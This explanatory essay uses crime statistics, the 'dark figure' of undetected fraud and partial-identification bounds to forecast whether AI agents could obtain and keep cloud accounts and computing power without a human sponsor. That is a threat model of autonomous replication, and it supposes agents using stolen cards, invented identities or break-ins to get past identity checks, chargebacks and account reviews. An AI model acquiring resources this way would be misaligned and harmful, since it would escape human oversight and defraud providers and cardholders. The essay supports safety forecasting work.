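# Undetected fraud, biased base rates and forecasts of AI agents' success

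## Why human fraud is used to predict what AI agents could do

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a large language model, that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Most agents run on computers that a person or a company pays for. AI safety researchers ask whether an agent could obtain accounts and computing power, pay for them and keep them without such a sponsor. This question is part of the study of autonomous replication, in which an agent copies itself to new machines and sustains the copies without human help. There is no long record of agents attempting this in the real world, so some forecasters look at people who have attempted something similar by defrauding banks, exchanges and cloud providers.

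*Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) argues that AI systems able to automate cyber campaigns lasting months could arrive within years if past progress continues. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, already examines some of the steps involved. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* lists test tasks in which an agent signs up for a cloud account, passes a simple identity check, or copies itself across a network of machines.

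### What stands in the way

Renting computing power requires an account and a means of payment. At sign-up, the provider asks the customer for proof of identity. Banks and exchanges call this identity check KYC, for "know your customer", and the law in most countries requires them to do it. Cloud providers often ask for less proof. The provider then checks the payment by asking the bank that issued the card to approve the charge, which the bank can decline.

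A customer who gets through both has an open account, but the provider's automated systems and staff keep reviewing it for signs of trouble. They can demand further proof, limit what the customer may use or close the account. The last obstacle is a chargeback, which may come weeks later. If the payment came from a stranger's card, the stranger may find the charge on a statement and dispute it. The bank then reverses the payment, and the provider, having lost the money, has good reason to close the account.

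A human sponsor removes most of these obstacles by supplying a real name and a valid card, and by answering when the provider writes. An agent that earned its money honestly would face little risk of chargebacks, but it would still have no identity of its own to show. An agent with stolen money might well have to rent machines in the ordinary way and meet the same checks. It could also break into other people's computers instead of renting. Fraud data have little bearing on break-ins, for which the relevant past cases are computer intrusions.

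### Forecasting from a reference class

Suppose a city plans a tram line and its engineers promise to open it in four years. An outside forecaster sets their plan aside and looks up 20 earlier tram lines in similar cities, six of which opened on schedule. Those 20 lines are the reference class, the set of past cases from which the forecaster calculates a base rate. The base rate is the share of those cases that succeeded, here 30 percent. The forecaster starts from that figure and adjusts it up or down for whatever is special about the new line.

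Calculating a base rate is easy, but choosing the reference class is harder. Suppose the new line will have a tunnel, as eight of the 20 lines did, and only one of those eight opened on time. Counting only the lines with tunnels lowers the base rate to one in eight. A narrower class resembles the new case more closely but contains fewer cases, and no formula determines how narrow it should be.

The source of the list also matters. A forecaster who compiled it from newspaper stories would find mostly lines that opened late, because newspapers rarely report punctual openings. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when something related to the outcome affects which cases one sees.

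Human fraudsters look like a natural reference class for AI agents. They go through the same sign-up pages, card networks and account reviews, and many of them also have no honest identity to present. They leave traces in police files, company logs, court judgments and victim surveys, which laboratory tests cannot fully replace. AISI's cloud sign-up task, for example, uses simulated verification by email and text message. Such a test measures whether an agent gets in, but it can show little about what happens when a reviewer takes a second look or a cardholder complains three weeks later. Fraud records include cases where those things happened, with real money at stake.

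### The dark figure of crime

Criminologists use "the dark figure of crime" to mean the crimes that occur but do not appear in a given set of records. Biderman and Reiss (1967), in *On Exploring the "Dark Figure" of Crime*, gave much the same definition and tied it to the statistics of whichever agency supplied the data. For example, a fraud case that a bank logs but never reports to the police belongs to the dark figure of the police statistics, but it is a recorded case in the bank's own file. A recorded case is an attempt or fraud that appears in the data set in use.

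Adolphe Quetelet, the Belgian astronomer and statistician whom popular accounts often credit with the concept, set out the problem of undetected crime, now called the "dark figure", in an 1831 treatise. In it, translated as *Research on the Propensity for Crime at Different Ages* (1984), he acknowledged that Alphonse de Candolle had raised the problem the year before. *Discovery of Hidden Crime* (Kivivuori, 2011) traces the German word *Dunkelziffer* to the 1908 dissertation of Shigema Oba, a Japanese prosecutor. *An Overview of the Research on the Dark Figure of Crime* (Haverkamp, 2020) also names Oba but says he followed an English expression, so the metaphor may be somewhat older than the German word. *Knowledge of the unknown* (Ledebur, 2021) finds an earlier awareness of the problem in criminal investigation in the German territories around 1800, when officials feared itinerant thieves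 and vagabonds.

Quetelet wanted to compare the propensity to crime across ages, sexes and seasons. He used the national court statistics that France had begun to collect in 1825, which recorded that 28,686 people stood accused before the assize courts from 1826 to 1829 and that the courts convicted 61 in every 100. These statistics covered only crimes that had come to light. Quetelet wrote that the comparison could work only if there were "a relationship pretty nearly invariable" between the offences known and judged and the unknown total. He assumed that there was, which made the undetected crimes seem harmless to the comparison. Without such a relationship, he wrote, everything that anyone had concluded from crime statistics would be false and absurd.

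A little algebra shows what the assumption achieves. Let C be the number of crimes committed in a year, R the number recorded and p the share that reaches the records, so that R = pC. Between two years,

R₂/R₁ = (p₂/p₁) × (C₂/C₁).

If p stays the same, the first factor on the right equals one, and recorded crime changes by the same proportion as real crime. Suppose recorded thefts rise from 100 to 120. Real thefts could have risen from 1,000 to 1,200 while p stayed at 10 percent, or they could have stayed at 1,000 while p rose from 10 to 12 percent.

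Quetelet believed that p varied by crime. He expected that in a well-ordered society nearly every murder would become known, poisonings perhaps less reliably, and many minor thefts would stay hidden. He named four things that govern p: how active the authorities are, how carefully offenders hide, how reluctant victims are to complain, and whether victims know they have been wronged. He argued that p would hold steady as long as these did. As support he pointed to the court figures, which stayed between 6,929 and 7,396 accused in those four years. This is weak support, because courts with a fixed number of judges and sitting days could produce a steady count even if the amount of crime changed.

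### Why the ratio does not hold

Historians disagree somewhat about how long scholars believed in the constant ratio. The encyclopedia article *Statistics* says they generally assumed it through the first quarter of the twentieth century, while Haverkamp says it was refuted in the middle of the century. Kivivuori leaves open how seriously anyone ever took it. The German statistician Georg von Mayr had abandoned it by 1917, arguing that people's readiness to report crimes varied with place, period and social class. The criminologist Thorsten Sellin rejected it in 1928.

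A crime enters the record only if someone acts on it, and how often that happens varies. Owners of stolen cars usually go to the police, because they cannot claim on their insurance otherwise. Sellin found that Philadelphia's department stores mostly did not report thefts. Finland's enforcement of its alcohol ban, which lasted from 1919 to 1932, differed so much between regions that the criminologist Veli Verkko used it to show that official figures were a poor index of crime. Sellin drew a general rule from such cases, that a statistic becomes a worse measure of crime with each step of official procedure between it and the crime. By that rule, fraud convictions are a worse source for a forecaster than police reports, and a provider's own log of suspicious accounts may be better than either.

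For most of this period nobody could measure p, since that takes a second count of crime that does not come from the police. Victim surveys eventually supplied one by asking a sample of people what crimes they had suffered and whether they had reported them. In the United States the decisive push came from the crime commission that President Lyndon Johnson announced in 1965. The National Academies' *Surveying Victims* recounts that scattered earlier studies, mostly European, had suggested that the dark figure might be "very large and highly selective", and that the commission's own surveys led towards a national one. The Bureau of Justice Statistics dates the first round of the national survey to July 1972, with businesses as well as households in the sample. The Office of Justice Programs' *1972 National Crime Survey* (2020) puts the number of households at 72,000.

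The organisers of the victim surveys wanted to supplement the police figures, but the surveys also tested Quetelet's assumption of a constant ratio between known and total crime. According to *Statistics*, they showed that even offences known to the police bear no constant relation to offences committed. *Brooding Over the Dark Figure of Crime* (de Castelbajac, 2014) reports that in England, some of the people who popularised the phrase "dark figure" used it to argue against victim surveys.

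Researchers surveyed residents of the German city of Bochum in 1975, 1986 and 1998. Haverkamp reports that the ratio of unreported to reported offences stayed about the same for theft but fell for deliberate bodily injury, and that part of the rise in recorded injuries came from victims' greater willingness to report them. Quetelet's assumption of a constant ratio therefore roughly held for theft in Bochum, but not for violence. The match for theft is only rough because two ways of calculating the ratio gave considerably different answers in the 1998 survey. The ratio also varies from place to place. ADR UK's *Measuring the dark figure of crime* describes model-based estimates for England and Wales in which the dark figure rose in 180 of 348 local districts between 2011 and 2017. Among the ten most populous districts, it fell in all but Liverpool. Some of these changes may be noise in the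 estimates, but all of them would have to be noise if the ratio were constant.

Surveys miss some crimes too. Haverkamp distinguishes the relative dark figure, which surveys can reveal, from the absolute dark figure, which consists of offences that the people involved do not recognise as crimes, have forgotten or will not disclose. Fraud is especially prone to fall into the second group because a successful fraud may leave its victim unaware of it, which is the last of Quetelet's four causes. If someone opens an account under an invented name and pays the bills, no cardholder finds a strange charge, and an interviewer could question every household in the country without hearing of the fraud.

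### Two problems with fraud as a guide

Quetelet needed p to stay the same from year to year. A forecaster who wants a success rate needs p to be the same for successful and failed attempts, and there is little reason to expect that. A fraud that succeeded at first enters the records only if someone later notices and records it, and the chance of that is its detection probability. A failed attempt enters the records only if someone bothers to log the refusal.

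Suppose a provider's file lists 100 fraudulent sign-ups, 20 of which led to a working account, so the base rate appears to be 20 percent. If another 30 fraudulent accounts were opened and never noticed, the true rate is 50 in 130, or 38 percent. If the sign-up page also turned away 400 attempts without logging them, the rate is 50 in 530, a little over 9 percent. The provider can't tell from the file alone whether 20 percent is too low because of the missing successes or too high because of the missing failures.

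The other problem would remain even if the records were complete, because a fraudster's success may not be a success for an agent. Many frauds are one-time cash-outs, which are complete once the fraudster has taken something of value, even if the provider closes the account the next morning. A self-sustaining agent would need continuing access to accounts, payment and computing power, which it would have to keep or replace month after month. A chargeback in the fifth week does not affect a thief who left in the first, but it could leave an agent without the machine on which it was running. The relevant measure for an agent is therefore the closure rate, the probability that a provider shuts a still-open account in a given period. This rate cannot be calculated from a tally of successful thefts. Nor can it be calculated from a count of the fraudulent accounts open on a given day, because such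 a count misses most short-lived accounts and overrepresents long-lived ones, a distortion that statisticians call length bias.

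## How a fraud reaches the statistics, or does not

A fraud leads to a conviction only if a series of people act on it. The target may block the attempt, or fall for it and never notice. A victim who does notice may take the fraud for an honest mistake, or tell nobody. The police leave some reports unrecorded and investigate only a small part of the rest.

| Step | Who decides | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
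| Attempt | The target's automated checks and staff | Blocked attempts that nobody logs |
| Noticing | The victim | Frauds that cause no visible loss, or a loss the victim overlooks |
| Recognition | The victim, or a firm's accounts staff | Frauds they take for a mistake, bad service or an unpaid debt |
| Report | The victim | Cases the victim keeps private or takes only to a bank |
| Recording | The national reporting centre, under government counting rules | Reports that do not meet the rules for a crime |
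| Investigation | A police intelligence unit, then a local force | Cases without a promising lead |
| Charge | Police and prosecutors | Cases with no suspect, weak evidence or an unwilling victim |
| Conviction | The court | Acquittals and collapsed trials |

The share of crime that reaches the records, p, is therefore a product of several smaller shares. Suppose victims notice 80 percent of successful frauds, recognise 90 percent of those as fraud and report 14 percent of the ones they recognise. Suppose also that the police record three quarters of the reports. Then

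p = 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.14 × 0.75 = 0.076,

or a little under 8 percent. If banks began to alert their customers sooner, or the police relaxed their recording rules, p would rise even though fraudsters had changed nothing. Of these four shares, only the 14 percent comes from a survey. The first two depend on frauds that surveys miss, so estimating them takes an audit or an experiment.

### What victims notice and report

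The main count of fraud against individuals in England and Wales comes from the Crime Survey for England and Wales. Interviewers ask a sample of people aged 16 and over in private households what crimes they have experienced in the past 12 months. According to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Review of fraud and computer misuse statistics for England and Wales* (2025), this survey is the most reliable source on fraud. The Office for National Statistics estimates from the survey that there were 4.2 million frauds in the year to March 2025 and 4.5 million in the year to June 2026, the newest estimate.

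About 3 million of the 4.2 million frauds involved a loss. The other 1.2 million may not include every failed attempt, so 71 percent is not a reliable success rate. If a bank refuses an application in someone's name, that person may never hear of it and so cannot mention it to an interviewer. Police figures do not provide a success rate either. The Fraud Act 2006, as the Office for Statistics Regulation summarises it, defines fraud as a dishonest false representation that someone makes in order to gain or to cause a loss. Under this definition, a false application is a fraud even if the bank turns it down. Recorded frauds can therefore include both failures and successes, and the national total does not separate them.

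Victims often have little chance to notice a fraud while it is happening. In the survey for the year to March 2025, the victim and the offender had no contact in 79 percent of all incidents and in 90 percent of bank and credit account frauds. These victims usually have to learn of the fraud from a statement or from their bank, and only 72 percent of people said they regularly check their statements.

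A victim can notice a loss without recognising it as fraud. A buyer whose parcel never arrives may blame the courier, and someone who sees an unfamiliar £6 charge may assume it is a subscription they forgot. Neither would report a crime, and they might not mention one to an interviewer.

Most victims who recognise a fraud don't report it to the authorities. The Office for Statistics Regulation cites an estimate that victims reported one in seven frauds to the police or to Action Fraud, then the national reporting centre, in the year to September 2024. Part of the reason may be that many victims lose little or get their money back, so, unlike the owner of a stolen car, they have little to gain from a police report. Among victims who lost money in the year to March 2025, 70 percent lost less than £250. Victims were fully reimbursed in 85 percent of the bank and credit account frauds that caused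 a loss, compared with 48 percent for consumer and retail fraud.

### Why the recorded total is so high

If victims reported one in seven of 4.2 million frauds, the authorities would have received about 600,000 reports. Yet the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2024 to 2025* (2025) gives 1,225,778 recorded frauds for the year to March 2025, about twice as many.

The recorded total is larger because most of it does not come from individual victims. Action Fraud recorded 299,046 of the offences. Cifas, a fraud prevention service whose members share information, supplied 381,709, and UK Finance, the financial industry's trade association, supplied 545,023. These two bodies pass on cases in which a member organisation was the victim. The recorded total is 29 percent of the household survey's 4.2 million, but this is not a reporting rate, because the survey leaves out organisations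 and so does not count many of the recorded frauds.

The industry cases also change the mix of frauds in the total. The Office for Statistics Regulation notes that all the UK Finance cases and most of the Cifas cases belong to one category, which covers cheques, payment cards and online bank accounts. That category makes up only about 8 percent of the frauds that people report to Action Fraud. A forecaster who treated the recorded total as representative of all fraud would greatly overestimate the share of card fraud.

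Without the industry cases, Action Fraud's 299,046 offences are only half of the 600,000 reports that the survey implies, even though they include some reports from businesses. The gap exists partly because the one-in-seven share includes people who went to their local police. Local forces tell these victims to contact Action Fraud, but the City of London Police, which ran the service, told the Office for Statistics Regulation that many never do.

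Other reports probably drop out at the recording step. The City of London Police received about 40,000 reports a month through Action Fraud, or 480,000 a year, but Action Fraud recorded only 354,622 fraud and computer misuse offences in the year to March 2025. Some of the missing quarter may have come from Northern Ireland, which Action Fraud also served. Most of the rest were probably reports that did not qualify as crimes under the counting rules. The official statistics also exclude cases that the Serious Fraud Office investigates itself, some of which are very large.

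In December 2025 the City of London Police replaced Action Fraud with Report Fraud. While the force moved its data across, the Office for National Statistics published no recorded fraud figures for the year to December 2025. Cifas used to pass on only some of its members' cases, which the police kept as information reports. It now sends every case that could amount to a crime, and the police record those that meet the rules.

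For the year to June 2026, the Office for National Statistics gives 348,944 direct reports, 405,990 offences from Cifas and about 1 million reports from UK Finance. The UK Finance figure rose by 79 percent in a year, mainly because the association got more of its members to share reports. Survey-estimated fraud rose by 11 percent over the same period. Together, the three sources equal about 39 percent of the survey estimate, up from 29 percent for the year to March 2025. This ratio rose by a third in 15 months, largely because of how organisations share their reports, whereas Quetelet assumed that this sort of ratio stays constant.

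### From a recorded fraud to a prison sentence

Local police forces never see most recorded frauds. Until the changeover, the National Fraud Intelligence Bureau, a unit of the City of London Police, read the reports and sent a case to a force only if it contained a viable lead. In the year to March 2025 it referred 50,715 frauds, about 4 percent of the number recorded. The Home Office explains that fraudsters often work anonymously online or from abroad and leave little physical evidence.

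The number of referrals had doubled from 24,870 the year before. Almost nine tenths of the increase came from referrals to London's Metropolitan Police, which rose from 4,834 to 27,832 and included one very large case. The bureau could bundle hundreds of offences together if it believed the same suspects were responsible, so a single investigation can change the national figure considerably without a similar change in police effort.

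Police closed 42,847 fraud cases with a recorded outcome in the same year. They found no suspect in 12,552 of them and dropped another 20,530 because of difficulties with the evidence, which include victims who did not support further action. Only 5,530 ended with a charge or court summons. That is roughly one charge or summons for every 220 recorded frauds, or one for every 760 frauds in the household survey.

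These ratios show only the order of magnitude. Fraud investigations can take years, so some of the 5,530 charges concern frauds from earlier years, and the Home Office can't link an outcome to the offence that led to it. The survey and the police data also cover different victims. The charge figures for the year to March 2025 are still the newest because the Home Office left the fraud chapter out of *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026) while the police move to the new system.

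Prison sentences are rarer still. Courts sent 983 people to prison for fraud in the year to March 2024, for an average of 22.4 months, according to the Home Office report *Economic and social cost of fraud 2023 to 2024* (Cornwell and Watkins, 2026). This figure counts people, while the charge figures count offences, and one person may have committed hundreds. Dividing prisoners by offences would therefore understate a fraudster's risk of prison. Even so, a study of convicted fraudsters draws on a tiny and heavily filtered part of all fraud.

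### Frauds against businesses

The most serious gap for a forecast about AI agents is that the household survey does not cover businesses, including the cloud providers, card processors and exchanges that an agent would have to deal with. If a fraudster rents computers with a stolen card, the cardholder may describe the charge to an interviewer, and the survey will then count it as bank and credit account fraud. The survey will not show that the charge paid for computing power, how long the cloud account stayed open or what the provider lost.

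The police figures do not fill this gap either. Only about a tenth of Action Fraud's reports came from businesses. Cifas, which has more than 750 members, including all the major banks, and UK Finance, which represents about 300 firms, report their members' cases, but a cloud provider that belongs to neither would have to report its own. The Office for Statistics Regulation calls fraud against businesses the key gap in the official data.

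The Home Office's *Economic Crime Survey 2024* is the main attempt to measure fraud against UK businesses. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 3,477 businesses between February and August 2024, and 27 percent said they had experienced fraud in the previous 12 months. This is a share of businesses, so a shop that received one fake invoice counts the same as a payment company that suffered 10,000 frauds. The survey also covers only the UK's roughly 1.4 million businesses with employees, and leaves out about 4.1 million that have none.

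The most common types of fraud were fake invoices, which affected 11 percent of businesses, requests to redirect a payment to a fraudster's account, at 7 percent, and investment fraud, at 6 percent. In the first two, someone tricks a business into paying money. An agent seeking computing power would more likely be a false customer, and the 27 percent figure is little help in estimating how often false customers succeed.

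A Home Office survey in 2020 found that one in five businesses had been the victim of a known fraud. The two figures are not evidence that fraud rose, because the 2020 survey covered only seven industries and mostly asked about a three-year period.

Cornwell and Watkins state that the survey could measure only the incidents that businesses had detected and were willing to disclose. The true number is probably higher, but estimating it was outside the survey's scope. Because firms can report only the fraud they detect, one with a good fraud team may report more than a careless competitor that suffered just as much.

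Businesses also seem reluctant to go to the police. According to *The Economic Crime Survey 2024*, a summary of the survey's results by the law firm Hogan Lovells, 32 percent of businesses that experienced fraud reported it to anyone outside the company. About a fifth of those, or roughly 6 percent of all the business victims, contacted the police or another enforcement body. The rate for individuals is about 14 percent, although that is a share of incidents and the business figure is a share of firms. Most of what businesses know about fraud apparently stays in their own files or goes to their banks.

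Cornwell and Watkins estimated the number of business frauds by multiplying the number of affected businesses by the median number of frauds per business. The median describes a typical firm, but extreme cases hardly affect it, so this method can greatly underestimate the total. If five firms suffered 1, 2, 3, 4 and 990 frauds, the median is 3, and multiplying it by five gives 15 frauds, when the real total is 1,000. Online payment and cloud companies, which deal with huge numbers of strangers, are likely to resemble the fifth firm. The method could therefore miss most of the frauds that matter for a forecast about agents.

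### When a fraud becomes a bad debt

A business may also record a fraud as something else. Suppose a cloud provider bills its customers at the end of each month. A fraudster opens an account for an invented person, uses £3,000 of computing power and ignores the bill. The provider closes the account after 60 days and writes off the £3,000 as a bad debt, meaning money it no longer expects to collect. It would make the same entry for an honest customer whose start-up had gone bankrupt.

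No chargeback will alert the provider, because no cardholder has lost money. Nobody will identify the loss as fraud unless an employee checks whether the customer ever existed, and there may be little reason to check once the money has gone. The business could then answer the Economic Crime Survey honestly and still leave the case out.

Recording frauds as bad debts could make the fraud count far too low. Suppose the provider has 1,000 unpaid accounts and has marked 50 of them as fraud. If one in ten of the other 950 belonged to an invented customer, the true number of frauds would be 145, almost three times the number in its file. But a forecaster can't count all the bad debts as frauds, because most may come from honest customers who ran out of money.

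Leaving out the 95 cases would bias a forecast, because in each of them the fraudster passed the sign-up check and used the service for weeks. They were successes for at least that long, and a file without them makes the identity check look more effective than it was. An invented customer who kept paying the bills would not even appear among the bad debts.

### How a few answers can decide a loss estimate

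Forecasters may also want to know how much money fraud brings in, since an agent would have to pay for its computing power. Estimates of losses are less reliable than counts of incidents, and Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research explain why in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011). To estimate a national loss, researchers multiply the average loss in their sample by the population. If they question 1,000 people to represent 200 million adults, each answer stands for 200,000 people, so one respondent who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the national total.

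A single answer can greatly change a survey's estimate of fraud losses. It can't do this in an opinion poll, because each person counts only once and mistakes in one direction tend to offset mistakes in the other. Nobody can report a negative loss, so a respondent who lost nothing can only err upwards. If most people lose nothing and a few lose a great deal, the estimate depends on whether the sample includes one of those few and whether that person remembers the amount correctly. The estimate can also be much too low, because a survey of ordinary size will usually miss the largest losses.

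Fraud losses in Britain are uneven. Of the roughly 3 million frauds that caused a loss in the year to March 2025, 70 percent cost the victim less than £250, so these 2.1 million frauds cost less than £525 million in total. About 1 percent, or 30,000 frauds, cost £10,000 or more each, which adds up to at least £300 million. If these larger frauds cost £20,000 on average, their total was £600 million, more than that of all the frauds under £250.

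Cornwell and Watkins limit the influence of extreme answers by sorting losses into bands and using the midpoint of each band. The top band, £40,000 and above, has no midpoint, so they assign it £60,000. A claimed loss of £5 million then counts as £60,000, which protects the total from a false claim but reduces it if the claim is true. Their estimate for individuals in the year to March 2024 is £3.2 billion, or £1,008 per fraud. A forecaster who used £1,008 as the expected income from a typical fraud would overestimate it, because most victims lose far less and a few large losses pull up the average.

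The estimate for businesses is weaker. It is that businesses lost £507 million to fraudsters, but the cost figures come from only 533 of the 3,477 firms surveyed. Cornwell and Watkins think the estimate is very likely too low, because such a small sample could easily miss the few firms with enormous losses.

### Complaints in the United States

The best-known American figures are counts of complaints, so they include only people who noticed a crime and reported it. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about 860,000 complaints in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion. Its figures cover extortion and other internet crimes as well as fraud. They can't be compared directly with the survey estimate of 4.2 million frauds in England and Wales, which includes frauds that nobody reported.

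The US Federal Trade Commission has tried to adjust its complaint figures to account for victims who don't report fraud. Older adults reported losing about $2.4 billion to fraud in 2024, but the agency's adjusted estimates of their actual losses ranged from about $10 billion to about $80 billion. The range is so wide mainly because nobody knows how often people with very large losses report them. If nearly all of them do, the estimate needs little correction for large losses, because the reported total already includes most of them. If they report as rarely as other victims, the estimate is much higher, because each large reported loss represents many unreported ones.

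## Calculating a success rate from incomplete records

A fraud file can be missing successes, failures or both, and the error in its success rate depends on whether it is missing a larger share of the successes or of the failures. Attempts fall into four groups, according to whether they succeeded and whether anyone recorded them. In a hypothetical example, fraudsters try 660 times to open an account with a provider. An attempt counts as a success if it produces a working account, however long the account lasts.

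| | Recorded | Unrecorded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 513 | 57 | 570 |
| Successful | 27 | 63 | 90 |
| Total | 540 | 120 | 660 |

The provider can see only the recorded column, so it would calculate a success rate of 27 in 540, or 5 percent, when the true rate is 90 in 660, or 13.6 percent. The file contains 82 percent of all attempts but only 30 percent of the successes.

### Correcting the recorded rate

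Quetelet needed to know only the share of all crimes that reach the records. To calculate a success rate, we need separate shares for successes and failures. Let d be the detection probability, which is the chance that a success reaches the records, and let q be the chance that a failure does. Let r be the success rate in the records and p the true success rate (p no longer stands for Quetelet's share).

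Out of N attempts, pN succeed and (1 − p)N fail. The records then contain dpN successes and q(1 − p)N failures. Dividing the recorded successes by the recorded failures gives

r/(1 − r) = dp / [q(1 − p)],

and rearranging this gives

p/(1 − p) = [r/(1 − r)] × (q/d).

p/(1 − p) and r/(1 − r) are odds, meaning successes divided by failures. A success rate of 5 percent equals odds of 1 to 19. The formula multiplies the recorded odds by q/d to get the true odds. N cancels out, so a forecaster can use the formula without knowing the number of attempts.

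In the table, d is 27/90, or 0.3, and q is 513/570, or 0.9. The ratio q/d is 3, so the true odds are 3 to 19, which is a success rate of 3 in 22, or 13.6 percent. Other values of q and d lead to very different answers from the same recorded rate of 5 percent:

| Chance that a failure is on record (q) | Chance that a success is on record (d) | q/d | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 18 | 48.6% |
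| 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 13.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.125 | 0.65% |

The true success rate of fraud is higher than the recorded rate only if failed attempts are more likely than successful ones to be recorded. It is lower if successes are more likely to be recorded, and the recorded rate is correct if both are equally likely to be recorded, even when half of all attempts are missing. Knowing that much fraud goes undetected is therefore not enough to show that the true rate is higher, though people often conclude that it is.

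Whether the recorded success rate is too high or too low depends largely on who keeps the records. A provider's sign-up software can log every refusal automatically, while a fraudulent account that opens successfully may never be detected. The provider's records will therefore tend to have a high q and a low d, which makes the recorded rate too low. In police records the rate is probably too high, because people seldom report an attempted fraud that cost them nothing.

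Two industry sources are extreme cases. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) counts a case only if someone lost money, so q is zero and every case in the file is a success. Shufti, an identity-check company, takes the figures in its *Identity Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from requests it declined after confirming an associated fraud, so d is zero, at least for frauds that passed the check, and every case is a failure. The formula can't recover the true rate from either file, because it would multiply zero by infinity.

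A forecaster who has no good estimate of d can work backwards from a possible true rate. If the recorded rate is 5 percent, the true rate can reach 20 percent only if q/d is at least 4.75. Since q can't exceed 1, d would have to be 0.21 or less. The forecaster can then judge whether about four in five successful frauds could plausibly have gone unrecorded. For a true rate of 50 percent, about 19 in 20 would have to be missing from the records.

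The calculated success rate is most sensitive to d when d is small. With q at 0.9, raising d from 0.05 to 0.10 lowers the rate from 48.6 to 32.1 percent. A forecaster would therefore need a fairly precise measurement of d when successful frauds are hardest to find. That measurement has to come from audits, experiments or other sources outside the file.

### The range that the records alone allow

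Often nobody can defend a particular value of d or q. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, the econometrician Manski (2026) reviews a method that needs neither, which he proposed in 1989 for samples with missing outcomes. It sets the missing outcomes first to their lowest possible value and then to their highest, and reports the range between the two results.

Let s be the share of attempts that appear in the records and x the success rate among the attempts that do not. Then

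p = sr + (1 − s)x.

We can calculate r, the success rate among recorded attempts, but not x, the rate among unrecorded ones, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose fraudsters make 1,000 attempts, of which 200 are recorded, and ten of those 200 succeeded. If all 800 unrecorded attempts failed, the true success rate is 10 in 1,000, or 1 percent. If all 800 succeeded, it is 810 in 1,000, or 81 percent. Without further assumptions, the true rate could be anywhere from 1 to 81 percent.

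The range is 80 percentage points wide because 80 percent of the attempts are missing, and a larger dataset with the same share missing won't narrow it. If there were a million attempts and 200,000 were on file, the limits would still be 1 and 81 percent. Manski distinguishes this sort of uncertainty from statistical imprecision, which shrinks as a sample grows.

Statisticians have long complained that such ranges are too wide. Manski recounts that William Cochran and two colleagues suggested a similarly cautious treatment of missing survey answers in 1954, and that Cochran later decided the resulting ranges were too wide to be useful. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) likewise describes worst-case bounds on treatment effects as often uninteresting in practice. A range of 1 to 81 percent is a poor forecast, but it shows that anyone who claims a rate of 5 or 15 percent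 from the same file got most of that precision from an assumption.

Fraud records are harder to correct than survey results because a provider does not know how many fraudulent attempts are missing from its records, whereas a survey organiser knows how many people did not answer. The 20 percent used for s in the example would therefore be an estimate. If s could be anywhere from 5 to 50 percent, the range for the true rate widens to between 0.25 and 95 percent.

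### Assumptions that narrow the range

The quickest way to get a single number is to assume that unseen attempts succeed as often as recorded ones, which makes the true rate 5 percent. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random", and Manski argues that it is rarely credible for data collected without a controlled experiment. For fraud, it holds only if q and d are equal, which would be a coincidence because refusals and successful frauds reach the records in different ways.

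Under Manski's "law of decreasing credibility", a conclusion becomes less credible as its assumptions become stronger. A forecaster can therefore start with weak assumptions and add stronger ones only as far as the evidence supports them. The table shows the results of applying several assumptions to the same file, which contains 20 percent of attempts and has a recorded success rate of 5 percent.

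| Assumption about the unseen attempts | Possible true rate |
|---|---|
| None | 1% to 81% |
| They succeed at least as often as the recorded ones | 5% to 81% |
| They succeed at most as often as the recorded ones | 1% to 5% |
| The odds of being on record differ between successes and failures by a factor of ten at most | 1.4% to 28.6% |
| The same odds differ by a factor of three at most | 2.4% to 11.9% |
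| They succeed exactly as often as the recorded ones | 5% |

An assumption about whether missing cases have a higher or lower rate than recorded ones is often the easiest to defend, because the defence can rest on how cases come to be recorded. For example, by 6 April 2020 Illinois had tested only about 0.5 percent of its population, so researchers could learn almost nothing from the test results alone about how many people had caught the virus. In *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, Manski and Molinari (2020) assumed that the infection rate was no higher among untested people than among tested ones, because people usually needed symptoms or contact with a known case to get a test.

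The equivalent argument for a provider would start with its logging system. If the software saves every refusal, all the unseen attempts must be successes, so it is safe to assume that they succeed at least as often as recorded ones. If the software deletes refusals after a week but staff keep every confirmed fraud for years, the opposite assumption may be easier to defend. A forecaster who doesn't know how the system works has no basis for either assumption.

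Assumptions can also rule out answers before anyone looks at the data. Manski and Molinari also assumed that between 10 and 40 percent of people who tested negative were infected. With both assumptions, they put the infection rate in Illinois between 0.1 and 51.7 percent. Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, objected that the second assumption kept the upper limit from ever falling below 40 percent, even if every test came back negative. A fraud forecaster can make the same mistake. If 80 percent of attempts are unseen, assuming that at least 10 percent of those succeed rules out an overall success rate below 8 percent, whatever is in the records.

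Stoye preferred to limit how strongly infection affected a person's odds of getting a test, which leaves the infection rate itself open. The table's two rows about odds apply his formula to fraud, with successes in place of infections and records in place of tests. The upper limit changes a lot depending on whether the factor is three or ten, so the choice needs evidence. Investigators might provide some by rechecking a random sample of open accounts and counting the frauds the provider had missed. This audit would give an estimate of d, and the provider's engineers could probably estimate q from the logging rules.

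Combining records from different providers can also narrow the range. Suppose one provider's records are consistent with a true rate of 2 to 52 percent and another's with 30 to 70 percent. If fraudsters succeed equally often at both, the rate must be between 30 and 52 percent, where the ranges overlap. Manski gives a similar example with the survival rates of three doctors' patients. The assumption of equal rates is hard to defend for fraud, because providers differ in how strictly they check customers and fraudsters may seek out the lenient ones. If the two ranges didn't overlap, the forecaster would know that either the assumption or one provider's records were wrong.

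*Partial Identification of the Dark Figure of Crime with Survey Data* (2024) shows how much such choices matter by applying the approach to the Crime Survey for England and Wales, allowing for people who give wrong answers about whether they were victims. Depending on the assumptions, the range for the dark figure, as a proportion, is as wide as 0 to 0.774 or as narrow as 0.351 to 0.411. The paper gives 0.31 to 0.51 as the credible range, which allows for errors in up to a quarter of the answers but assumes that nobody reports a crime that did not happen. That assumption seems reasonable for burglary but may be less so for fraud, since a customer can mistake a forgotten subscription for a theft.

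### Attempts, accounts and offenders

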